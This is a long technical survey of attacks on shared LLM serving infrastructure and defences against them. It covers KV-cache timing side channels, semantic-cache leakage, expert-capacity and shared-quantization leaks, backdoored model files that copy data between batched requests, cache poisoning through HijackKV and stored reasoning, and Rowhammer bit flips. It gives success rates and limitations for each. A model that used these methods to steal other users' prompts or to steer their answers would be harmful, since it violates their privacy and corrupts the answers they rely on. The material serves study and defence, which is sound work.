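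InputSnatch determined how much of a prompt had hit the cache with 87.13% accuracy, according to Abu Bakar's *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026). In a medical setting, the attack extracted the exact details in 62% of cases. According to Addagada, that figure is for disease names. The rate was 13.5% for descriptions of symptoms, which can be worded in many more ways. Song and colleagues object that the method works only if the attacker knows the template, but an attacker who can use the same application can easily meet that condition.

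### PromptPeek: watching the order of replies

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS 2025) presented the PromptPeek attack and tested it on SGLang with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and one A100 GPU. At the time, SGLang prioritised waiting requests whose opening was already in the cache, so a correct guess at another user's prompt was processed before the wrong ones. The attacker could identify the correct guess from the order of the replies, without precise timing measurements.

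PromptPeek relied on the order in which the server admitted requests, though later papers, including Addagada's, describe it as a timing attack. That description obscures the remedy, which is to admit requests in order of arrival, as Sun and Xiao found SGLang 0.5.16 does. This removes the signal PromptPeek used but leaves differences in response time.

Wu and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker who knew the template and wanted the user's input succeeded in 99% of cases, and one who knew the input and wanted the template succeeded in 98%. An attacker who knew only how the model splits text into tokens succeeded in 95%. These rates count partly recovered prompts as successes, so they can't be compared with Early Bird's token accuracy or InputSnatch's exact extractions. In one example, an attacker who knew the template recovered a user's gender, age, weight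 and height with 60 requests.

The victim's text has to stay in the cache while the attacker tests guesses. Abu Bakar notes that PromptPeek recovered less text with more than about 200 simultaneous users. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users produced less than one request per second. A busier server with the same memory would have overwritten the victim's text sooner.

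### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache reuses answers for prompts with similar meanings. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the embeddings of earlier prompts. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.8 by default in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache), the user gets the stored answer and the model doesn't run. A hit in GPTCache takes about 0.14 seconds, while a miss can take several seconds. An attacker can therefore detect a hit without precise timing or the victim's exact words.

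Song and colleagues tested leakage through a shared cache by placing GPTCache in front of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The simulated victim asked for a meeting agenda about a named patient with a particular illness, wording the request differently each time. The attacker detected the victim's prompt in 81.4% of cases with one test request and in 95.4% with five differently worded requests.

With five requests, the average false-positive rate was 5.6%, but half of the prompts in that average were unrelated to the scenario. The attacker wrongly reported a match in 15.2% of cases when the victim had asked about the same patient with a different illness, and in 6.2% when the victim had asked about a different patient with the same illness. A match was therefore better evidence of the patient's name than of the illness.

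InputSnatch also attacked semantic caches and, according to Addagada, extracted between 43% and 100% of the targeted content across thirteen areas of law. Song and colleagues point out that InputSnatch left the attacker's own prompts in the cache, where they can produce false matches.

Song and colleagues propose replacing personal details with placeholders before the cache compares prompts. This added 6 milliseconds, about 4% of the time a cache hit takes, but they did not measure how well it stops the attack. Their list of details to replace includes names, email addresses and card numbers but not illnesses, so an attacker might still learn that someone had asked about a rare disease. Giving each tenant a separate index would prevent this, but it would also end all reuse between tenants.

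### How load affects the signal

Cache hits are easiest to detect on a quiet machine. Addagada measured them on an Apple M4 computer running llama.cpp, an engine unrelated to vLLM. A 781-token opening took 1,861 milliseconds when it missed the cache and 173 when it hit. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that this time difference grows with the length of the cached text and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster GPUs and under heavier load.

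Abu Bakar studied the effect of load on a live vLLM server that other people were using. The server ran an eight-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA GB10 processor. Abu Bakar timed the same request before and after the server cached its text, while background programs sent extra traffic.

One measure of the signal was the effect size, the difference between the average miss and hit times divided by the typical spread of the timings. It fell from 0.78 with no workers to 0.21 with two, so most of the loss came with the first steady extra load. If the timings followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible advantage from a single measurement would fall from about 0.30 to 0.08. The effect size was 0.14 with four workers and 0.08 with eight, but with 12 runs at each level, these further drops could be chance.

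In a second experiment with 120 runs, Abu Bakar varied how much of the measuring time overlapped with the added traffic. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every hit is faster than every miss. Abu Bakar also calculated how often an attacker would be right by taking a majority vote over nine pairs of timings, assuming the pairs are independent.

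| Measuring time overlapped by added traffic | AUROC | Cached request faster in one pair | Correct after nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 61% | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Nearly all | 0.574 | 58.4% | 69.9% |

The signal was weakest at intermediate load. Abu Bakar suggests that on-and-off traffic often changes between the two measurements of a pair, while constant traffic slows both about equally. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Effect size correlated more strongly with swings in the number of simultaneous requests (−0.42) than with the amount of overlap (−0.11). The experiment ran one load level after another, so changes in other users' traffic could also have affected the result. When Abu Bakar alternated between three levels instead, the signal was again strongest without added traffic and weakest at the middle level.

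Four workers also reduced the effect size, from 3.42 to 0.51, when vLLM ran one model across two machines. In two small trials with SGLang, the effect size rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and from 0.36 to 0.47, but neither change was statistically significant. SGLang was sharing its GPUs with a production vLLM service, so these trials had no baseline free of other load.

Abu Bakar does not regard load as a defence, because operators don't control it and it disappears at quiet times. An attacker can wait for such a time or repeat the measurement. Even at the weakest point, AUROC stayed slightly above chance. The majority vote also ignores the size of each time difference, so a more careful attacker could do better. Generating artificial traffic to hide the signal would take capacity from paying users.

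These weak readings are compatible with Sun and Xiao's near-perfect detection under load. Abu Bakar timed only the request that might hit the cache, while Sun and Xiao got their strong signal from the requests queued behind it.

### Targets in the laboratory and in real services

These experiments did not measure how often attackers target real users this way. The researchers supplied the texts they tried to detect, even on Abu Bakar's live server, and none searched an operator's logs for attacks. But the opportunity existed outside the laboratory. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, cites an audit from late 2024 in which 7 of 17 commercial providers shared caches between users.

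To estimate how many prompts contain something worth stealing, Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector on three collections of conversations. It found personal information in 19 to 27% of prompts. This probably overstates the share of private prompts, because their examples of personal information include a question about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin. Wu and colleagues also explain that one of the collections, UltraChat, consists of conversations between two chatbots. When Pennas and colleagues hid the personal details, a small language model guessed 23 to 53% of them correctly. This result measures how predictable the details are, but not how often an attack on a cache would succeed.

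### Defences that look for private text

In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that using separate caches raised the time to first token by 2 to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Their system, SafeKV, is designed to avoid most of this delay by separating only private text.

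SafeKV, which runs on SGLang, treats every new cache block as private at first. It then uses fixed rules to check for obvious patterns such as email addresses, and a one-billion-parameter model to check for less obvious ones. For fewer than 8% of requests, the smaller model's result is uncertain, and the large model being served classifies the block using the earlier conversation as context. SafeKV shares a block only after it passes these checks, which run in the background and don't delay replies.

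On a server with eight H20 GPUs, SafeKV slowed serving much less than separate caches did. In conversations with a 235-billion-parameter model, the first token arrived 11.7% later with SafeKV than with full sharing, and 50.4% later with separate caches. SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches. In tests with sensitive prompts, there were on average more than 94% of measurement periods in which the attacker couldn't reliably tell cache hits from misses.

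Pennas and colleagues object that any private text the detector misses remains exposed. Chu and colleagues' own results support this concern. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary prompts but only about 50% accurate on longer ones where the context mattered. The large model did much better on these, but it checks only the cases where the small model is unsure, so it doesn't catch the small model's confident mistakes.

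SafeKV also monitors shared blocks and makes them private again if their use looks suspicious. To judge this, it divides the number of different users by the number of hits. The paper describes the trigger once as an unusually high ratio and once as a persistently low one. In the experiment, a low ratio triggered the safeguard and reduced the attacker to guessing. A low-ratio trigger catches one account that keeps testing the same text but would miss an attacker who spreads the tests over many accounts. It also acts only after repeated hits, so it cannot stop a single test.

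*CachePrune* (2026) also shares text that is not sensitive, but in smaller pieces. Its stated goal is to prevent the direct recovery of tokens "identified as sensitive", so it too depends on identifying those tokens correctly. The goal does not include hiding that someone used a particular public document.

### CacheSolidarity: restricting text after suspicious use

CacheSolidarity, also titled PrefixWall, records which user first created each cached block and flags the block when a second user hits it. From then on, users can reuse only their own cached text beyond that block. The system doesn't examine what prompts mean. Pennas and colleagues added it to vLLM 0.8.5 and measured up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each user.

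The system's designers acknowledge two gaps. The system can't protect the first block of a prompt, because there is no earlier block to flag. It also can't stop an attacker whose first guess is correct, because the flag appears only after the cache hit. Across four collections of prompts, 0.01 to 1.35% of prompts had personal information in the first block, and a language model guessed the hidden details on the first try in 1.5 to 5.0% of cases. These low figures apply to attackers who have to guess the text, not to those who already have it.

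The flags also leak information, because whether a block has one depends on what other users have sent. Sun and Xiao could therefore use the flags to detect cached text.

To save time, CacheSolidarity switches off its restrictions when load makes the response times of hits and misses hard to distinguish. But it checks only the time to first token, not the requests queued behind a hit, so it could switch off the restrictions while an attacker can still detect hits.

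### KVGov: a separate key for each tenant

Addagada's KVGov gives each tenant a salt computed from the tenant's verified identity and a secret on the server. Computing the salt and the lookup key took about 1.3 microseconds longer than computing an unsalted key. The main drawback, as with any scheme that gives tenants separate salts, is that tenants can't reuse each other's cache entries. In simulation, the success rate of all three attacks fell from 100% to zero. Both figures follow from how the simulation works, as Addagada acknowledges, so the case for KVGov depends on its cryptography.

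Clearing the cache at the end of each session is a lower-overhead alternative, but in the simulation PromptPeek still succeeded in 19.5% of trials and InputSnatch in 9.8%. The attacks still work because an attacker can act while the victim's session is open.

Leaving a common opening unsalted recovers some of the lost speed, and a longer opening recovers more. For a prompt of 2,119 tokens, Addagada estimates that KVGov would keep 93% of the benefit of full sharing if the common opening were 2,000 tokens long, and 63% if it were 1,500. Addagada extrapolated both figures from the timing of ordinary hits and misses.

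## Experiments on leakage between requests in the same batch

Batching should not let one request affect another's answer. The requests share the model's weights, but the engine computes each output from that request's own data. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested this on small text classifiers. They held a text and its batch size fixed and replaced the other texts in the batch. The text's scores were bit-for-bit identical in all 1,080 comparisons on GPUs.

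Batch size can change a model's output. Computers round after each addition, and a GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so the last digits can differ. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks and all the text that follows. When Kasa and colleagues raised the batch size from 1 to 32 for GPT-2, an early small language model, the output for all three test prompts changed within 14 tokens. This makes it harder to check whether a response came from the stated model. But the change depends on the shape of the batch, not on what the other requests contain.

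Researchers have found three ways the content of one request can affect another's output. Some mixture-of-experts models make requests compete for the same parts of the network, some engines round every request's numbers using one shared scale, and a tampered model file can copy data between requests.

### Competition for experts

Mixture-of-experts models contain layers made up of many small networks, called experts, and only a few experts process each token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) reports that, among models with published architectures, the ten ranked highest on the comparison site Artificial Analysis all have this design.

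In each such layer, a component called the gate scores how well each expert suits a token, and the token usually goes to the k experts with the highest scores. Other requests don't affect this choice unless the operator limits how many tokens an expert can process. The limit is usually a multiple of the average load, which is kN/n for N tokens in the batch and n experts. Once an expert is full, later tokens may have to skip it.

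Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker can use a limit on how many tokens each expert processes to change another user's answer. They tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that uses two of eight experts per token. In a batch of 96 tokens, each expert receives an average of 2 × 96/8 = 24, and they set the limit to 38. The victim's request, a simple sum, came last in the batch, and the attacker controlled the other seven requests. After 60 rounds of random changes, the attacker's tokens filled one expert, the victim's token skipped it, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

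This answer was easy to change, because the model had given the correct digit a probability of only 26% and the wrong one about 20%. The researchers had also added the limit for the experiment; Mixtral normally has none and so isn't vulnerable. The attack failed when each expert could take at least half of the batch's tokens. It also failed when the researchers shuffled the order of the requests. Only removing the limit, or raising it to the size of the whole batch, rules out the attack.

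Expert-choice routing reverses the selection. For each expert, the layer ranks all tokens in the batch by their scores and processes the top K, where

K = γN/n

and γ is the average number of experts per token. Every expert gets the same load, but whether it processes a given token now depends on the other tokens in the batch.

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues used the competition between tokens for places at an expert to recover a victim's text. If the attacker guesses the text correctly up to some token, the guessed token and the real one get identical scores. When the two tie for the last place at an expert, their order in the batch decides which one gets it, and the attacker can detect the outcome in their own output. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, letter by letter, with about 100 requests for each letter.

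The experimental setup was far from a deployed system. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its gate with expert-choice routing and rounded internal values to create exact ties. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the position of each request in the batch and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly. The attacker also had to work out which experts had processed a token. Two layers of eight experts allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, and each further layer multiplies that number by 256. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems at present. Checking a guess at the victim's whole message is much easier and takes only two requests to the target model.

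Current chatbots have little reason to use expert-choice routing. They generate one token at a time, but expert choice ranks tokens against later ones, which don't exist yet during generation (*Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, 2026). Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 choose experts for each token separately, according to *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-OSS-20B does the same, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). Companies rarely publish such details for closed models. Even when experts are chosen separately for each token, the attack by Hayes and colleagues may still be possible if an operator limits how many tokens each expert can process.

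Newer designs could bring the dependence back. A chatbot can use expert choice if the model ranks different users' current tokens against each other, but *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) warns that this raises privacy concerns when tenants share a server. It proposes comparing each token's score with a stored cutoff instead. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) revives expert choice for models that process many tokens at once.

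Oncescu and colleagues propose speeding up decoding by having requests in a batch share experts. Decoding slows down as a batch needs more different experts, because the GPU has to load each one from memory. If every token uses 8 of 128 experts, 16 tokens need about 82 different ones on average. The proposed method keeps each token's top few experts and fills its remaining places with experts that other tokens in the batch already need. This reduced the time spent in the expert layers by 39% on a 30-billion-parameter model and 15% on a 235-billion-parameter one, without a significant loss of accuracy. But it also makes part of each tenant's computation depend on other tenants' requests. The same kind of dependence made the two earlier attacks possible, though nobody has shown that an attacker could exploit it here.

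### A shared rounding scale

Quantization speeds up a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits, often eight. The engine divides each number by a scale and rounds the result. In dynamic quantization, it calculates the scale during each step from the numbers it is about to round. If it uses one scale for the whole batch, a common formula is

scale = (largest number − smallest number)/255.

Suppose the attacker's row in the batch contains the numbers 0 and 0.37. If the victim's row contains 0 and 2.55, the scale is 2.55/255 = 0.01, and the attacker's 0.37 becomes 37 steps of 0.01, which is still 0.37. If the victim's row contains 0 and 7.65, the scale is 0.03, and the attacker's 0.37 rounds to 12 steps, or 0.36. The attacker's input is the same in both cases, so the change in the result reveals something about the victim's numbers.

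When Kasa and colleagues replaced only the other texts in a batch, a GPT-2 classifier's raw scores changed by up to 0.77, and up to 2 of 64 texts received a different label. Neither the scores nor the labels changed when the scale was fixed in advance instead of being set across the batch. If a content filter used a batch-wide scale, other users' messages could therefore affect whether it blocked a borderline message.

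Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* that an attacker can recover another user's text from these rounding changes, a leak they call Quantamination. The attacker's and victim's requests form a batch of two, and the attacker sees the probability of the top token in their own output. Using a copy of the model, the attacker looks for the victim token that would produce the same probability. The researchers tested texts of up to 20 tokens and stopped each run after four hours.

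| Model | Source of the victim's text | Runs finished, out of 100 | Tokens recovered correctly | Candidates tested per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

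The accuracy figures include only runs that finished. TinyStories-1M was trained on children's stories, so it predicted the next word of encyclopedia and news articles poorly, and most runs on those articles timed out.

It is unclear whether the attack would work on a commercial service. The largest model tested had 135 million parameters, and only the attacker and the victim ever had requests in the batch. Foerster and colleagues argue that an attacker could fill the other places in a larger batch, but they didn't test this. They also assume that the attacker's and victim's requests stay together until one finishes, but under continuous batching, other users' requests can join at any step and change the scale. The attack also has to match log probabilities to within a millionth. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial provider 20 times with random sampling turned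 off, the probabilities varied noticeably.

The leak depends on the engine's configuration. Foerster and colleagues found batch-wide scales in vLLM's default mode for converting a model to an eight-bit format called FP8 as it loads, and in an optional SGLang mode. Batch-wide scales were also the default in the dynamic quantization of PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, two general-purpose frameworks. Most other eight-bit modes in vLLM and SGLang calculate a separate scale for each token. vLLM's *Online Quantization* still lists the FP8 mode with a batch-wide scale, but notes that on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, Ada and Hopper, the ordinary linear layers use a scale per token. Whether this mode leaks may therefore depend on the GPU.

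Using a separate scale for each token, instead of one for the whole batch, removes the leak completely because no other request affects the rounding. It is usually more accurate, since one unusually large number no longer makes the rounding coarser for every request. It can also be faster on modern GPUs because they don't have to search the batch for its largest and smallest numbers. A scale fixed in advance also prevents the leak but can't adapt to unusual inputs.

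### Model files that mix requests

A model file can contain the sequence of operations the model performs as well as its weights. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who edits these operations can make a model copy data from one request in a batch to another. The model behaves normally until a request contains a secret trigger. The edited file needs only ordinary model operations, unlike malicious model files that run code on the server.

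The backdoor can send a victim's output to the attacker or replace it with text the attacker chooses. Both attacks succeed whenever the trigger works, because the model just copies the data. A third version steers the victim's output, for example by making the model repeat the user's question. With the best choice of layer, this version succeeded in 93 to 100% of cases on three models of two to eight billion parameters, compared with 5 to 8% without the backdoor.

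The attacker has to get the altered file onto the server and doesn't control who shares a batch, so targeting a particular person is difficult. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties who convert popular models to other formats and share them online.

The Batch Isolation Checker, a proposed defence, examines a model before anyone uses it. It numbers each user's place in the batch and tracks these labels through every operation. If any part of an output could depend on more than one user, the model fails the check. To save memory, the checker stores only the smallest and largest label for each value. For example, a value that depends on users 3, 5 and 7 has the labels 3 and 7, and the checker detects the mixing because these differ.

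Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It proved that 361 kept requests separate and found leaks in 269. The leaks were unintentional and came from dynamic quantization that used one scale for the whole batch. The checker reached neither result for the other 1,050 files. It needs a rule for every operation in a model, and it can't handle models in which the size of the data depends on its content.

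Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check. But each proof covers only one set of input sizes, and a backdoor could activate at another, so an operator has to check every set in use. Each proof also assumes the serving software works correctly.

### Tracking who owns each piece of data

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, instead assume that an attacker has taken over the serving software. As a demonstration, they used a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to make the engine read the wrong part of the KV cache. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same time, both received a reply addressed to Alice.

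Their defence, GIFT, puts a small trusted program, the monitor, between the serving software and the GPU. Each user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. The serving software schedules the requests without being able to read them, and the monitor decrypts them just before they go to the GPU.

The monitor labels each section of GPU memory with its owner, either a user or the model itself. It also has a rule for how data flows from inputs to outputs in each GPU operation. If an operation adds two tables row by row, for example, each pair of rows must belong to the same user, and the resulting row gets that user's label. The monitor blocks any operation that would mix two users' data, and encrypts each output with its owner's key. Even if an attacker compromises the serving software, a user should receive only output computed from their own data and the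 model.

GIFT doesn't protect against side channels such as cache timing, and it doesn't guarantee that answers are correct or that the service stays available. Its guarantee also depends on its rules, which are partly written by hand and so far cover 29 families of operations. If an operation's source code is unavailable, developers have to infer the rule from the operation's behaviour and may miss a leak.

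Earlier methods for tracking data on GPUs slowed programs by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7. GIFT checks one operation on the CPU while the GPU is still working on earlier ones, and it reduced throughput by at most 4.1% on vLLM. A version that also uses special hardware to protect data from the cloud provider reduced throughput by up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding.

The encryption also prevents a gateway from filtering content, because the gateway receives only encrypted tokens. Any classifier that reads prompts or replies would have to run inside the protected part of the system. The ownership rule prevents users from sharing KV cache entries, which rules out prefix caching between them.

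Using a separate scale for each token is a much simpler way to stop Quantamination, but it doesn't address experts' capacity limits, backdoors or compromised software. GIFT's rule should also forbid a batch-wide scale, because calculating one mixes users' data. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, and their performance tests didn't include mixture-of-experts models.

Giving each tenant a separate batch would stop all three kinds of leakage between tenants, including any that researchers haven't yet found in a model's operations. But decode throughput is roughly proportional to batch size, so splitting a batch of 16 small tenants with one request each could cut throughput to about a sixteenth. A large customer who can fill a batch alone would lose little. Separate batches also might not have stopped the attack on vLLM, because the KV caches of different batches can still share the same GPU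 memory.

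## Experiments on tampering with cached data

An engine computes a cached block once and reuses it for later requests. vLLM never rewrites a full block, and by default nothing checks that its contents are still correct. If they are wrong, every request that reuses the block gets an answer based on the wrong keys and values. This can go on for hours. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) cites records from one large provider in which 99% of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but those holding system prompts stayed in use for up to 1,200 minutes.

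Bugs can corrupt cached data without an attacker. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 past bugs in how vLLM and SGLang manage the KV cache, and found eight new ones. In its example of one vLLM bug, two requests share a block containing the words "It is". The engine writes the second request's next word, "job", in the wrong position, so its keys and values replace those of "is". Every later request that reuses the block then reads "job" instead of "is". Nothing crashes, because the engine has written to a valid address.

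Ordinary memory-checking tools miss these bugs because they treat the whole KV cache as one piece of memory. KVGuard records which requests may read or write each block and which entries the engine has filled, and it can stop the engine at the first violation. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it increased the time per output token by an average of 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. On a one-billion-parameter model, the slowdown reached a factor of 3.67. Cheong and colleagues intend it for development and testing, not for permanent use in production.

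Attackers can cause similar damage deliberately. The most worrying attacks need only ordinary requests, which any customer can send. Others require the attacker to run a program on the same machine or have write access to the cache.

### Attacks through ordinary requests

With exact prefix caching, ordinary requests can't change the keys and values another tenant receives, unless the engine has a bug or two texts produce the same hash. A cache hit requires every token from the start of the prompt to match, so the stored numbers are the ones the engine would have computed without the cache, apart from small rounding differences.

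Some newer systems give up this guarantee to get more cache hits. A company's list of frequently asked questions, for example, may follow different instructions or documents in each prompt, so exact prefix caching rarely helps. Position-independent caching looks up a passage by its own tokens and reuses its keys and values wherever it appears. But those keys and values also depend on the text that came before the passage when the engine first computed them.

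Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, placed various openings before a passage and compared the passage's keys and values with those computed without an opening. The keys differed by about 50% on average and the values by about 25%. In a separate test, adding 20% noise to the cache was enough to change the model's output.

Developers had treated this mismatch as a quality problem. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of questions from the HotpotQA dataset correctly without caching and 58% with position-independent caching. A system called CacheBlend, which has a commercial version, reduces the loss by recomputing a small share of the reused tokens in their new context. Recomputing 10% of them raised accuracy to 68%.

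In the HijackKV attack, the attacker sends a widely used passage after an opening designed to steer the model toward a particular wrong answer. If the engine caches the passage, it reuses keys and values shaped by the attacker's opening when a later user sends the same passage. The user's prompt contains none of the attacker's text, so a filter that reads the prompt finds nothing suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three models of about eight billion parameters each, using 200 questions from each of four datasets. The tampered passage made up 30% of the user's context, and the system recomputed 10% of the reused tokens. The models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 75 to 100% of cases. When the researchers placed 1,024 tokens of unrelated text before the question, the average success rate on one model was still 55%.

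The high success rates require a copy of the target model. When the researchers designed the openings on Llama-3.1-8B and used them against six other models, four gave the attacker's chosen answer in 32 to 46% of cases and the other two in 9 to 18%. The answer changed in some way in 62 to 97% of cases, so an attacker without a copy of the target model can change answers more reliably than control them.

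Recomputing more tokens weakens the attack but loses much of the time that caching saves. In the HotpotQA tests, recomputing half of the reused tokens lowered the attack's success rate to 31–49%. Recomputing 80%, the most effective setting, lowered it to 11.5% but had 3.5 times the overhead of recomputing 20%. An attacker who expects some recomputation can also design the opening to withstand it.

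The attacker's version of the passage also has to enter the cache before an honest user's version and stay there until a victim needs it. The main experiments assumed both conditions were met. Popular passages are probably in the cache already, and obscure ones are rarely reused, so Zhang and colleagues consider moderately shared documents and code files the most likely targets. The researchers did not test a production service.

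Operators can limit position-independent caching by keeping a separate cache for each group of users who trust each other, which prevents an outsider from supplying the cached passage. They can also compute each passage on its own before storing it, so that an attacker's opening text cannot affect the result, although some quality is still lost. Zhang and colleagues also suggest refusing to reuse a passage if recomputing part of it gives very different numbers. The right threshold may be hard to find, because reuse without an attack also produces large differences.

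Stored reasoning creates a similar problem. Log-augmented generation keeps the KV cache of earlier answers and reuses it for similar questions, which can improve the new answers. The system may keep the cache for only the final part of an answer, but that cache still reflects the discarded reasoning before it. In October 2026, Zhu, Jung and Szyller showed in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* how an attacker could exploit this through an ordinary chat interface. The attacker leads the model through misleading reasoning to a harmless-looking reply, and the system stores the cache of the reply.

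The researchers tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on science and programming questions. When a user asked the same question as the attacker, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer or faulty code in 40 to 79% of cases. For related questions, where the system had to retrieve a suitable entry, it succeeded in 16 to 46%. A detector for malicious instructions flagged only 1% of the stored replies.

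Part of this effect came from the stored reply, which contained the attacker's answer. To isolate the effect of the discarded reasoning, Zhu and colleagues computed a second cache from the reply alone. With this cache, the attack succeeded less often on every model and dataset. The retrieval results probably overstate the danger to a real service, because the researchers filled the store with the attacker's entries. A real store would also contain legitimate entries, which could be retrieved instead.

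Zhu and colleagues also ran HijackKV on these tasks with a limited computing budget, and it succeeded between 2% and 68% of the time. The near-perfect results in the original study therefore depend on the task and on how much effort the attacker puts into the opening.

Zhu and colleagues suggest preventing attacks through stored reasoning by inspecting all the text that contributed to a cache entry, including the discarded text. A system could also recompute the cache from the retained reply before storing it. This removes the discarded text's hidden influence but requires another prefill, and it may reduce the benefit for honest users.

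### Faults in memory hardware

In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, including rows it has no permission to change. The attacker has to run software on the same machine as the engine, so someone who can only send requests to the model can't carry out the attack.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, studied what a single flipped bit would do to a shared block. They simulated the faults by changing bits in software while vLLM served an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. All requests began with the same instructions, which were about 100 tokens long. The researchers tested each of the 16 bit positions in a cached number, running 2,400 trials in all.

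At 13 of the 16 positions, a flip changed 20 to 50% of the answers that relied on the block, and the answers almost always stayed fluent. In one answer, "Hydrogen or Helium" became "Hydrogen or Oxygen". A flip at the most damaging position changed 92% of answers, but usually turned them into repetitive nonsense that an operator would easily notice.

The fault affected only requests that shared the damaged block. In 120 trials, the answers to requests with a different opening never changed. The researchers also sent 100 requests after each of 240 flips, and the share of changed answers stayed constant while the damaged block remained in the cache.

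In their November follow-up, Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated the faults again, but this time checked whether correct answers became wrong, since a changed answer can still be correct. The results below are for one of the bit positions that leave the text fluent.

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Changed answers that were wrong | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
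| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

Reading the damaged block would make about 3.8% of otherwise correct multiple-choice answers wrong. Even without a fault, batching the requests differently made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong.

The tampering mostly affected questions the model already sometimes got wrong. These made up 11% of the trivia questions but accounted for all the trivia answers that became wrong. To an operator monitoring the answers, the errors would therefore look like ordinary mistakes. In another test, the system prompt prohibited medical advice. In 11 of 30 flips, the model refused a request as instructed but then made a medical claim, although this affected only two of the 100 requests tested.

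Other researchers have flipped bits in GDDR6, the memory used on some GPUs. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, nobody has yet placed a flip in a long-lived shared block, or shown Rowhammer flips on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, such as the A100 and H100. vLLM's maintainers declined the pair's report and proposed patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

Error-correcting memory is the simplest protection. It corrects one flipped bit in each small group of bits and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. In experiments on an RTX A6000 GPU, it detected 94 errors and missed one, which silently corrupted data. Some cloud providers leave it off by default because it takes up memory and slows the GPU.

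### Faults in the table of blocks

The engine also keeps a table of which blocks each request uses. In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) attacked this table instead of the cached data. Each entry is a block number, so one flipped bit can direct a request to another tenant's block. For example, a flip can change block 5 (101 in binary) to block 7 (111).

If the altered entry belongs to the attacker's request, the reply can reveal the victim's text. If it belongs to the victim's request, the attacker's text can influence the victim's reply. In software simulations, altering one entry revealed another user's text on all seven models tested, which had one to nine billion parameters. In one example, an attacker who asked about flu received treatment advice for another user's lung cancer.

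Wang and colleagues also simulated altered replies in 248 medical scenarios by replacing a patient's symptoms with a milder version of the same complaint. In 5.2% to 41.1% of cases, the reply recommended less urgent care than before but still seemed to fit the patient's question. The rate depended on which model gave the advice and which of five other language models judged the replies.

The researchers then produced the fault physically on a computer with DDR4 memory, using the CPU version of vLLM. They ran 20 campaigns of up to 90 minutes each. Of 142 periods of rapid memory access, 70 redirected a request to the planned block, and 60 of these had the expected effect on the reply. The median period lasted 15.2 seconds. Three of ten campaigns revealed a victim's text, and eight of ten altered a victim's reply. Each fault redirected one request for the rest of its reply, whereas a fault in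 a shared block affects every request that reads the block.

The researchers gave these attacks advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack. They used a kernel module, which runs with the operating system's privileges, to place the table in vulnerable memory. A method that did not use the module succeeded in 36 of 302 attempts. The researchers also paused the engine during each period of rapid access and started a fresh copy for each attempt, which made the block numbers predictable. On an engine that has used all its blocks, the attacker may hit a random user's block or none at all. Wang and colleagues did not attempt the physical attack on a GPU.

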